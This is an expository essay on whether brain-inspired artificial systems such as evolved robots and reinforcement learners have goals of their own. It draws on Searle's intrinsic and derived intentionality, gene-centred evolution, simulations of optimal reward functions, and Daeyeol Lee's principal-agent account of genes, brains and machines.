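# Can brain-inspired artificial systems be agents? Intrinsic agency, derived agency and the evolved function of the brain

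## Agents, brain-inspired systems and the question of whose goals they pursue

In the minimal sense shared by philosophers, biologists and computer scientists, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Humans and other animals are the usual examples. Writers disagree about whether machines could also be agents, and much of the debate concerns brain-inspired systems, which are artificial systems that copy some feature of brains, such as their network structure or the way they learn. Some writers hold that such a system could have intrinsic agency, acting for goals of its own. Others hold that it could have only derived agency, because its apparent goals would always belong to someone else, such as a designer or user. Both camps appeal to evolution, because brains evolved by natural selection and, on the gene-centred view, evolved as a means of getting genes copied.

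### Two robots that find their chargers

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes an experiment in Lausanne in the 1990s that illustrates the question. Floreano and Mondada put a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across into a small walled arena. A tower of lamps stood in one corner, over a patch of black floor that served as a charger. The robot's battery lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and driving onto the patch recharged it instantly.

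A small neural network steered the robot, and nobody programmed a route to the patch. A genetic algorithm, a computer version of natural selection, searched for good connection strengths. Each candidate network drove the robot for one "life", and networks that scored well left more copies, with random changes, in the next generation. The score at each step was V(1 − i), where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises near a wall. Networks therefore scored well by driving fast and keeping clear of walls. The formula has no term for the charger, and time on the patch added nothing to the score. But a robot that recharged lived longer, up to a cap of 150 steps, and so had more steps in which to score.

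After ten days and 240 generations, the best network sent the robot back to the patch when about a tenth of the charge remained, less than two seconds before the battery would have run out. The robot steered around the patch when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was nearly empty. Floreano and Mondada call finding the charger and returning on time "sub-goals created by the agent itself".

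That phrase is only half right. The formula didn't include the return to the charger, but the experimenters had it in mind. They built the charger, the lamps that mark it and the battery gauge, set the short life, and ran the experiment to see whether the robot would discover the place. No single robot learned anything, because the connection strengths stayed fixed during each life and changed only between generations. The battery was also just a number in a computer. Real power came through a cable, so a robot that "ran flat" ended its trial undamaged.

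A team in Hamburg produced similar behaviour more directly, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring more of a numerical signal called reward. The reward function sets how much reward each situation or action yields. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Humanoid Robot Charging in a Home Environment*, Navarro, Weber and Wermter (2011) worked with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that runs for at most 45 minutes on a charge. Their reward function gave 1 for reaching the docking position and 0 for everything else. Letting a real robot move around until it happened to reach the dock would have been slow and risky, so people steered it there 50 times and the team ran the learning algorithm on the recordings. In the best version, the robot then docked by itself from eight of ten starting positions.

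The algorithm estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After every step it compares the estimate with what came next, and the difference, called the prediction error, raises the estimate if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. In the simplest version in the Hamburg study, the estimate for the last move into the dock starts at 0 and the move brings a reward of 1, so the error is 1. The algorithm corrects half the error each time, so the estimate rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1. The move before that brings no reward itself, but the algorithm credits it with 65% of the next move's estimate because it leads towards the reward. Over many runs the values settle at 1 for the last move, 0.65 for the one before and about 0.42 for the one before that, so a robot that favours actions with high values will walk to the dock.

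The case for calling docking the engineers' goal looks stronger than in Lausanne, because they wrote it into the reward function to get a robot that needed less human help. However, according to lecture notes from the University of Auckland that use docking on a charger as their teaching example, the reward function may be part of the robot or known only to an external teacher. The algorithm receives the same numbers either way, so anyone who thinks this difference affects whose goal it is needs a reason from outside the algorithm.

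### What counts as an agent

Even simple systems can have minimal agency. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, expecting some actions to turn out better than others, choosing, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They count as agents both a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light and dodges threats, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust builds up. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

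Consciousness is not on that list, and some writers think it should be. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes agency depend on an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, and concludes that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. By contrast, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives an account of AI agency that requires no human-like mental states. Including consciousness in the definition gives a quick verdict, but it shifts the whole dispute to consciousness, where evidence is harder to find. *AI Narrative Breakdown* also argues that AI systems behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers build in. This argument is weaker, because nobody has shown that brains can't be described in a similar way.

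Intelligence is also distinct from agency. Chai and Railton point out that researchers don't usually call a program that recognises handwritten digits or predicts protein structures an agent, even if it does so extremely well, because it takes no action beyond producing its answer. They do see a causal link between intelligence and agency, because a system that acts finds out when its expectations were wrong and so has more to learn from. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, got better as its developers took human input away.

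In product announcements, an "AI agent" is usually a large language model, a network trained to predict text, which a company has equipped with software tools, memory and some means of planning. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, call such systems "agentic", meaning that they give an impression of goal-directed autonomy. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means organisms. Chai and Railton are more willing to call such systems agents, but they agree that for now people mostly set the end goals, as when a passenger names a destination, and the system chooses the steps. They add that the idea of agency does not require this arrangement to last.

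Economists use "agent" in yet another sense, to mean a party to whom someone else, the principal, delegates a job. They usually assume that the agent has interests of its own and study what happens when those interests diverge from the principal's. Neuroscientists tend to stress persistence. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and treats it as the defining feature of animal behaviour. Meeting that standard doesn't settle whose goals a system pursues, since a loyal servant can pursue a master's goals for decades.

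These questions rarely come up with humans because, as Wong (2025) explains in *Interrogating artificial agency*, philosophers of action have mostly asked whether a movement is something a person does, like raising a hand, or something that happens to the person, like a knee jerk. That question assumes that the person is an agent, which would first have to be established for a robot or a language model.

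### From borrowed meaning to borrowed goals

The contrast between intrinsic and derived comes from the philosophy of mind, where it concerned meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief or a desire is. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compares three remarks. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real desire to drink, which has intrinsic intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because the lawn only behaves as if it had a desire, and its intentionality is merely as-if. It is literally true to say that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty", but the sentence has that meaning only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

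The same distinctions apply to a person, a thermostat and a book. The person intrinsically wants the room warmer. The thermostat "perceives" the cold only in the as-if sense. The sentences in the book really are about something, because of the people who write and read them. Searle thinks nobody can seriously give up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if. If acting as though it had a goal were enough for something to have one, a dropped stone would be trying to reach the centre of the Earth. He also quotes a pharmacology article's description of the gut as "a highly intelligent organ", and doubts that anyone believes the gut is intelligent in the same sense as they believe brains are.

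Writers on AI have applied this scheme to goals. Wong describes a view on which digital agency is parasitic on human agency, and likens it to Searle's view of meaning. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, write that the agency of robot swarms and of groups of reinforcement learners is "derived rather than intrinsic", because people outside these systems specify their objectives and the systems adapt only within their tasks, without the open-ended self-maintenance of living things. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, conclude the same about any learner that gets its reward function from an engineer. In their view, adding a reward for curiosity doesn't make its agency intrinsic, because an engineer wrote that reward too.

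There are two ways to deny that the charging robot has a goal of its own. One is to say that it has no goal and that talk of one is shorthand. The other is to say that the goal is real but belongs to the experimenters. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* mixes the two. It puts the "intentions" of AI systems in scare quotes, which suggests that they are only as-if intentions, and then says that outsiders set them, which suggests that they are derived.

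The analogy between meaning and goals is also weaker than it looks. A string of French words would mean nothing if nobody had ever used it to mean anything, whereas the Lausanne robot would keep returning to its black patch even if every experimenter forgot what the patch was for. That hardly makes the goal the robot's own, since a thermostat also keeps working in an empty house. But anyone who calls the goal derived has to explain what still ties it to the designers. The two grounds that Solé and colleagues give are outside objectives and missing self-maintenance, and one can hold without the other. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, but a sheepdog keeps itself alive.

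Evolution adds a further difficulty, because brains are products of natural selection. Philosophers of biology define a trait's selected function as the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of that trait. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood because pumping kept ancestors alive. A trait can therefore have a purpose without a designer who intended it.

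On Searle's account, a purpose of that kind does not make a brain's goals borrowed. By "intrinsic" he means real rather than imitated or borrowed, and something intrinsic can still have a cause. He takes consciousness to be an evolved trait, as biological as digestion, so a person's thirst is no less real for having an evolutionary origin. Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history.

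### What brain-inspired systems copy

Brain-inspired systems copy the brain in several quite different ways. Artificial neural networks loosely copy its structure. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, and learning or selection adjusts the weights. The Lausanne robot ran on a network with five units between its sensors and its motors, and large language models have the same basic ingredients on a vastly larger scale. Language models still differ from brains in important ways. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that they learn in one long, expensive training phase and then run with fixed weights, whereas animals learn over seconds, hours and years.

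Reinforcement learning copies a learning rule. Neuroscientists have long compared its prediction error with the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. The match is imperfect. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of a situation, whereas the standard algorithm uses a single error for all of them. A variant also copies drives, by tying reward to internal quantities, such as energy, that have to stay within bounds. This idea is older than modern AI. Solé and colleagues recall the cybernetician Ross Ashby's homeostat, which randomly changed its own internal connections whenever it left a viable range.

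Spiking networks imitate the brief pulses real neurons use to signal, and neuromorphic hardware builds brain-like computation into the physics of a chip. The aim is largely to save energy. Fellous and colleagues attribute part of language models' energy use to the need to simulate them on digital computers, whereas a brain computes directly in its physical material.

Other designers copy the brain's division of labour. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) matches software modules to brain regions: perception to the visual and auditory cortex, planning to the prefrontal cortex, memory to the hippocampus, and emotion to the amygdala. The modules themselves may have nothing brain-like inside them. The "visual cortex" can be an off-the-shelf object detector, and a language model stands in for part of the prefrontal cortex.

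The most literal approach is to copy the wiring of a nervous system. Anatomists have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and a modeller can use such a map instead of training the connections. But the map leaves out a lot, including how strong each connection is and how the body's chemistry changes its effect.

Whether any of these systems is an agent depends on which feature matters for agency. A neuromorphic chip may copy the brain's spikes faithfully but only sort photographs. The Lausanne network is a very crude model of a brain, but it made the robot's behaviour depend on its energy, much as an animal's behaviour depends on hunger. Searle imagines silicon chips taking over the work of a brain. In one version, the chips reproduce the brain's power to cause conscious states. In another, they reproduce only the relation between inputs and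 outputs, and the person behaves exactly as before but has no inner life. Copying the brain's function is therefore not enough if consciousness is what matters for agency, though the material makes no difference if what matters is learning from results.

### Four positions

The main positions differ on that choice of feature. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* ties intelligence to survival and self-replication, which suggests that a machine has no goals of its own until it reproduces. A biological tradition focuses on self-maintenance instead, and Wong cites its definition of an agent as an organisation that regulates its interactions with the environment according to norms set by its own survival. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether observers need to attribute beliefs and desires to a system to understand what it does, and holds that evolved brains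 are in the same position as a designed robot. Patrick Butlin, also a philosopher, asks whether a system learns to choose its outputs based on their results, which reinforcement learners can do.

| Position | Criterion of agency | What evolution contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Machines serve human goals until they reproduce themselves | The system's goals serve its own survival and replication | It produced brains in the service of self-replicating genes; machines that do not replicate have no comparable stake |
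| Only self-maintaining living things are agents | The system continually produces and repairs itself, and would fall apart if it stopped | It shaped the ways organisms stay alive, but it needs self-maintaining units to work on, so it cannot be the source of their agency (Hamidi and Deacon) |
| Evolved brains have derived purposes too | Attributing beliefs and desires captures patterns in the system's behaviour that other descriptions miss | It did for brains what engineers do for robots, so if design makes goals borrowed, human goals are borrowed as well |
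| Learning from consequences gives a system its own goals | The system learns which outputs lead to more reward and adjusts what it does | It set the basic rewards of animals, as an engineer sets those of a machine; the criterion concerns the learning, wherever the rewards came from |

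## The view that brains evolved to serve genetic fitness

The gene-centred view starts from three facts: cells copy their genes and pass the copies on (replication), the copying sometimes goes wrong (variation), and some variants affect bodies in ways that lead to more copies (selection). If a mutation gives a predator slightly sharper claws, the predator catches more prey and raises more young. About half of the young inherit the mutation, and after many generations sharp claws are normal. Each predator dies, and the share of its genes found in a descendant halves with every generation, to about one thirty-second by the fifth. But a gene can last for millions of years as a line of copies, so gene-centred biologists measure evolutionary success by the number of copies a gene leaves.

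The biologist Richard Dawkins made this view famous in his book *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In *A Survival Machine* (1996) he describes an animal as a robot that carries its own blueprint. Anything that eats the robot also destroys the blueprint, so the blueprints that remain are the ones that built robots good at surviving and reproducing. On his account, limbs, eyes and brains are equipment for getting genes into the next generation. Dawkins credits the idea to earlier biologists, including W. D. Hamilton and George Williams, and describes his own contribution as putting rhetoric into it. That rhetoric can mislead, because genes are stretches of DNA and have no wishes. When biologists say that genes build a brain "for" something, they are describing the brain's selected function.

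### Hamilton's rule

An animal that risks its life for another looks like a badly built survival machine. Hamilton explained in the 1960s how such behaviour could evolve anyway. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, counted in offspring it fails to have, and b is the benefit to the relative, counted in extra offspring. The relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. (Any two people have nearly identical DNA, but that general similarity doesn't help one variant to outcompete another.)

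For full siblings, r is 1/2. Suppose a woman has inherited a rare gene from her mother, who had one copy of it and one of the ordinary version. The mother passed on one or the other at random to each child, so the woman's brother has the gene with a probability of 1/2. If the gene makes her help him so that she has one fewer child and he has three more, it spreads. Her lost child would have carried the gene with a probability of 1/2, so the expected loss is 0.5 copies. Each of his three extra children carries it with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, so the expected gain is 0.75 copies. With only two extra children, the gain would be 0.5 and would equal the loss. For the gene to spread through help to a half-sibling, with r = 1/4, the half-sibling has to gain more than four children for each one she loses, and a first cousin has to gain more than eight.

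Hamilton's rule describes which genes become common, so the woman doesn't have to do this sum or even know that genes exist. A gene that made her fond of whoever she grew up with would usually lead her to help her biological siblings, but it would make her just as fond of an adopted brother.

### Why decisions are left to brains

Genes affect behaviour by influencing which proteins cells make. This process can build a body over weeks or months, but it is far too slow to help an animal dodge a hawk. Dawkins compares genes to aliens who want to control events in a distant galaxy. Their messages take millions of years to arrive, so instead of sending orders they send a program that covers every eventuality in advance, for a computer there to run. In an animal, the brain is that computer. The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee describes the same relationship in economic terms, with genes as the principal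 and the brain as the agent.

A program that listed every eventuality would be impossibly long. No inherited instruction could specify which tree in a squirrel's wood has the most nuts this year. Selection can only build in what stays useful from one generation to the next, such as a liking for nuts, so animals have to learn the rest.

An animal can't perceive its fitness, so a brain whose only goal was to leave as many copies of its genes as possible couldn't tell which of a million actions had helped. The result comes years later, often after the animal has died. Reinforcement learning has the same trouble with distant rewards. With the settings of the Hamburg charging robot, where each move gets 65% of the value of the next, the first of twenty moves towards the dock would be worth about 0.0003 times as much as the last. Hunger, pain and sweetness serve as proxies for fitness because they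 arrive within seconds and correlated fairly well with it in the environments where they evolved.

Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote in the work described below, reached the same conclusion about human preferences. In evolutionary terms, the best preference for a person who fully understood how the world works would be to want as many descendants as possible. Nobody understands the world that well, so valuing intermediate things like food and sex for themselves gives people an evolutionary advantage.

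### Searching for the best reward

A group of computer scientists and a psychologist tested this reasoning in simulations. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, kept apart two quantities that are easy to confuse. The fitness function scores a whole life from outside, whereas the reward function supplies the signal that the learner learns from. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average:

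r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one learner's life with a given reward function in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness of that life, E is the average over many lives, and "arg max" gives the reward function with the highest average fitness.

In the first experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The team tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, so it penalised thirst even though thirst didn't directly affect fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based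 on fitness alone also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and animals with much larger penalties drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

The second experiment put food in two boxes. A closed box always held food, but the animal had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could gain no fitness in its youth. The search covered 54,000 reward functions, and the best of them gave −0.01 for opening a box while hungry and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Animals with this reward spent their youth running between the boxes and opening them, which looks a lot like play, and they already knew what to do when the food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point,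 and later tended to wait beside one box for it to close.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a simulated bird that searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the right spot. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The reward combined a term for eating with a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move in the same situation. Repeating a move immediately earned a bonus of 0, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9.

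| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only (the same as fitness) | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random moves | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird with fitness as its reward did far worse than one that moved at random. Its planning program predicted what would happen next from its current observations alone, so after the bird found a worm in one place, the program kept predicting worms there and the bird got stuck. The novelty bonus didn't correct this mistake, but it kept the bird moving, and the bird ate more than 370 times as many worms.

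There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The fitness-based reward is among the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse than it, and only the size and form of the difference are informative. Singh and colleagues also made a difference likely. They chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile, and they offered the bird a novelty bonus because they expected exploration to help. The advantage also depends on the learner's limitations. They accept that, in a stable environment, a learner with enough time and a good enough view of its surroundings could reach the fittest behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. Real animals have short lives and see little of the world, so the limitations are realistic, but the numbers are not measurements of any real species.

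*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation that is closer to nature than an exhaustive search through thousands of reward functions. Its virtual animals are born, die and pass on their reward functions with mutations. Rewards evolved, though not when food was too plentiful. Smaller rewards for movement evolved where food was sparser and occasionally moved around. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for the normal food.

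Psychologists call play and exploration "intrinsically motivated" because animals do them for their own sake. Intrinsic agency is a largely separate idea that concerns whose goals a system pursues. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Sex is more directly linked to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

### When proxies and fitness come apart

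A proxy works only as long as it predicts the thing it stands in for. A taste for fat was useful when fat was scarce, but a single burger can now contain more fat than a person needs in a day, according to a review of Keith Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* in *Metapsychology*. Contraception separates sex from reproduction. Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system without supplying anything the body needs, and well-fed laboratory animals will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

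In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich bases an account of human freedom on the difference between what helps genes replicate and what people want. He fully accepts Dawkins's view that people exist because they once made good vehicles for copying genes, and he thinks most people who say they believe in evolution get this backwards by supposing that genes exist to reproduce people. But he argues that people need not keep serving the purpose that produced them. Fast, automatic mental systems carry most of the genes' programming, in his account, while slower analytic reasoning lets people notice what those systems prompt them to do, compare it with what they want from life, and override it. He calls this the robot's rebellion and thinks humans are the only organisms ever to have contemplated one.

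Stanovich's standard for which ends count as a person's own comes partly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. As Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* explains, a heroin addict may want heroin and also want not to want it. People who have such preferences about their preferences can side with some of their desires against others.

Resisting an evolved desire and acting against genetic fitness are both called rebellion here, but a person can do either without the other. According to Prospect's *what drives the human*, couples who use contraception pursue their own goal of pleasure and frustrate the genes' goal. Pleasure is itself one of the evolved proxies for fitness, though, so these couples are following an evolved motive in circumstances where it no longer leads to children. A dieter who turns down a burger does overrule an evolved appetite, but for the sake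 of a long and healthy life, which may well be good for the dieter's fitness.

Reflective goals also have causes, which raises the question of what makes them the person's own. Stanovich worries about ideas that spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them. Metapsychology adds that people's goals may be bad for them even on reflection, since an addict might think it over and decide to carry on. That is a fair objection to treating a person's own goals as a guide to what is good for them, but a harmful goal that the addict has thought through can still be the addict's own.

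The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2021) raise a different objection in *Adaptationism*. They argue that scientific knowledge, an understanding of markets and other modern goals are the wrong standard for judging human rationality, because human reasoning didn't evolve to serve them. This may answer the charge that evolved habits of thought are defective, but it doesn't establish which goals people should pursue today, which is the subject of Stanovich's argument.

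### The view that brains serve the organism

Some biologists think the gene-centred picture is wrong to locate purpose in genes. In a survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), the science writer Philip Ball calls for a shift from genes to organisms, because it is organisms that do things. He doesn't think this has to threaten standard evolutionary theory. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, go further and hold that there is no life without agency, since even basic life processes are things an organism does.

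The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has developed a version of this view that focuses on brains. He argues that evolution and experience shape an animal's nervous system so that what the animal senses has a meaning for it, such as food or danger, and the animal acts on those meanings. In his view, the animal's reasons are its own because they concern its survival and its past. Genes helped shape the nervous system, but the animal itself decides how to act.

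A related idea is that the brain's basic task is to regulate the body. Brains raise blood pressure as people stand up, and make animals drink before they become dehydrated. If that is what brains are for, the beneficiary would seem to be the living body. Clark Hull's drive theory was an older and stricter version, in which all motivation comes from bodily needs or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting them, but the evidence went against it. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, even crossing electrified grids to do so, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Exploration helps animals find food in the long run, which explains why selection favoured curiosity but doesn't show that the rats were trying to correct a bodily deficit.

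Regulation also gives way when it conflicts with reproduction. The males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon afterwards. Males lived longer when experimenters kept them away from females. The male's brain is therefore producing behaviour that harms his body. The gene-centred view explains this easily, because males that behave this way leave more offspring.

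That example comes from DiFrisco and Gawne's *Biological agency* (2025, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*), which criticises the organism-centred view. They use it to argue that nobody can tell which behaviour is good for an organism, in the biological sense, without asking what selection favoured. They argue that the goal-directedness of bacteria, plants and most animals is simply adaptation. In their view, selection explains why a wound heals and cell biology explains how, so saying that the organism was pursuing the goal of healing adds nothing testable. They also reject the idea that simple organisms have a little agency and humans a lot, because birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, yet it doesn't help to say that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree.

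DiFrisco and Gawne recognise a second kind of goal-directedness, which depends on mental representations of goals. Humans can invent goals unrelated to fitness, such as winning a game. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco describes agency as a psychological concept that people traditionally use for human behaviour. He objects to extending it to all of life. A critic of artificial agency who wants to contrast machines with humans can therefore accept everything DiFrisco and Gawne say about bacteria.

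Ball replies in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that selection gives organisms their goal-directedness and doesn't replace it. Hunger is an adaptation, but a biologist can't infer from this how the brain represents hunger or what a hungry animal will do. Foxes evolved to chase hares, yet a particular fox may give up because it is tired, has cubs to look after, or doesn't think it can catch this one. Since all those responses evolved too, "it's an adaptation" is true of whatever the fox does and can't be used to predict its behaviour.

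Ball is right about the fox, because explaining where a capacity came from doesn't explain how it works. But DiFrisco and Gawne already pair selection with detailed mechanisms, so Ball still has to show what a general theory of agency would add to the study of those mechanisms. He thinks it would explain how organisms set priorities among conflicting goals, which is a reasonable aim but so far mostly a plan. The dispute matters less to the question of whose goals a brain pursues than its tone suggests, since both sides agree that selection produced goal-directed animals and neither thinks that genes make an animal's decisions for it.

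### Three claims about brains and fitness

Arguments that the brain's goals are borrowed because it evolved often conflate the claims that selection caused brains to exist, that genes benefit from brains, and that brains aim at fitness. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are better supported than others.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that natural selection produced brains, but this historical claim does not settle what any brain is trying to do now.

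Genes also benefit from brains, in the sense that genes which helped to build good brains left more copies. This is true on average over past generations, but the genes of someone who never has children or helps a relative gain nothing from that person's brain. The organism can benefit too, since the same brain usually helps both persist. And something can benefit in this sense without having goals. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose that something is a candidate for having goals only if it can still maintain itself and reproduce after being moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Most organisms pass this test. A human gene fails, because without the right position in a cell's copying machinery it does nothing and eventually decays. The test borrows from the tradition that grounds agency in self-maintenance, so people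 outside that tradition may not accept it, but it would be hard to find another test that a single gene passes and a whole animal fails.

The claim that brains aim at fitness is the weakest. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, animals rewarded only for fitness did worse than animals with the best rewards, which also covered thirst, opening boxes or novelty. DiFrisco and Gawne mention insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently because they mistake them for water. An insect that aimed to leave offspring would have a reason to stop doing this, but these insects are responding to a cue that used to mark a good place for eggs. People can aim to have as many descendants as possible, but very few do.

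Bourrat and Barron argue that goals depend on the period an observer has in mind, and they consider it as legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to produce offspring as to say that its goal is to catch prey. Producing offspring is a reasonable description of what cheetahs' lives tend towards. But if "aim" means something that guides behaviour from moment to moment, the cheetah aims at the gazelle it is chasing, because it changes course when the gazelle does and has no running count of its descendants to guide it.

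Without the claim that brains aim at fitness, it is hard to argue that a brain's goals really belong to its genes. The Hamburg engineers wanted their robot to reach its charger, so the robot could have derived that goal from them. Genes don't want anything, so a cheetah can't derive its goal of catching prey from its genes in the same way.

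## The view that machines serve human goals until they reproduce themselves

Daeyeol Lee, the Johns Hopkins neuroscientist who describes the brain as the genes' agent, thinks replication separates organisms from machines. In *Birth of Intelligence* (2020) he defines intelligence as life's ability to solve complex problems in many kinds of environment for the sake of its own replication. Defining intelligence as solving problems in varied and uncertain environments is fairly standard. Lee added life's own replication because somebody has to decide what counts as a good solution. "Who picks the problem?" he asked in a 2023 talk reported by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter.

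By Lee's definition, bacteria have a little intelligence, as does the Venus flytrap, which counts the electrical signals that its prey sets off, but no existing machine has any. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), he calls machines "surrogates of human intelligence", while acknowledging that they had already overtaken people at Go and poker. Their success at hard problems is not evidence against his view, because intelligence in his sense requires goals of one's own. This makes it closer to intrinsic agency than to ability. His doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon also follows from this definition, so it is not a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

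In the neuroscience podcast episode *BI 080 Daeyeol Lee* (Brain Inspired, 2020), Lee accepted that memory and object recognition can run on many kinds of hardware, and said he would have no logical objection to calling a self-replicating machine intelligent. He writes, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that present-day AI does not qualify because its makers designed it "to solve the problems chosen by humans".

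### A chain of delegation

Lee traces delegation back to the origin of life. On one hypothesis, early life used RNA to store information and to speed up chemical reactions. The more stable DNA later took over storage, and proteins, which come in more shapes, took over the chemistry. Brains continued this division of labour by taking over decisions that genes are too slow to make. Lee admits that this language makes evolution sound purposeful and uses it as a shortcut.

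Principal-agent theory is about what terms a principal should offer to an agent who knows more. An insurance company, for example, can't see whether a customer is driving drunk, so it needs terms that encourage careful driving. In his book, Lee lists five assumptions of the theory and argues that all five hold for genes and brains. He discussed three on the podcast. The agent's actions must affect the principal, and a brain's decision to use contraception affects whether its genes get copied. The agent must know more than the principal, and the brain learns about its surroundings far faster than genes could. The principal must set terms that the agent can accept or refuse but not rewrite. Lee thinks genes do this by largely specifying how the brain develops. They set outcomes to aim for, such as good food or a good mate, and leave the individual actions open. He compares this to a Mars rover,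 which wouldn't need sophisticated software if people on Earth steered it with a joystick.

He applies the same logic to people and AI. In a review for The Next Web, Ben Dickson describes the result as nested loops. Genetic evolution is the slow outer loop, and learning within a lifetime is a faster loop inside it. AI is a third loop that develops even faster but stays within the limits of the other two.

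Lee infers that people will control computers as long as computers don't physically reproduce, just as the brain remains the genes' agent because it can't replicate itself. His own comparison counts against this, because people still use contraception and become addicted to drugs even though their brains can't replicate themselves. Lee points out that evolution eliminates brains that prevent the copying of their own genes, but it does so only after those brains have acted. People can also withdraw a faulty program, provided they notice the fault in time.

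### The argument step by step

Lee doesn't present his case as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Solving a problem requires a standard for what counts as a solution.
2. If the standard belongs to someone else, so does the intelligence that the behaviour expresses.
3. Living things have a standard of their own, which is replication, and things that don't replicate have none.
4. Today's machines do not physically replicate themselves, and people choose their problems.
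5. Today's machines therefore act for human goals, and will do so until they reproduce themselves.

Comparing systems clearly requires a standard. A plane travels further than a hummingbird and carries more, but the hummingbird copes better with changing conditions, so which one flies better depends on the measure. Replication appeals to Lee because it is an objective measure. But an objective measure of a system's behaviour need not be the system's goal. An engineer can count a robot's successful dockings as objectively as a biologist counts chicks. Animals act on proxies for fitness, such as hunger, rather than on fitness itself.

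Lee could reply that dockings matter only because somebody wants the robot to dock, whereas genes have no wants, so a bird's standard can't be derived from them. The bird and the charging robot do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that the bird's goals are its own, since a river also reaches the sea without serving anybody's wishes, and it has no goals.

Lee argues that intelligence belongs to whoever's standard the behaviour meets, and uses a parasitic worm, *Leucochloridium paradoxum*, as an example. Infected snails tend to sit in exposed, sunny places, where birds eat them. This is bad for the snail but good for the worm, which needs a bird as its next host. Lee concludes that the worm's intelligence drives the snail's behaviour, and that an AI system's behaviour likewise expresses its designer's intelligence. However, the snail already had goals for the worm to override, whereas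 a robot has none before engineers write its first reward function.

People also use their own intelligence on problems that others choose, as when an accountant solves a client's problem. Lee could answer that the accountant took the job for her own reasons, such as the pay, and could have turned it down. That is fair, but Lee's argument then depends entirely on the claim that only things that replicate can have such reasons.

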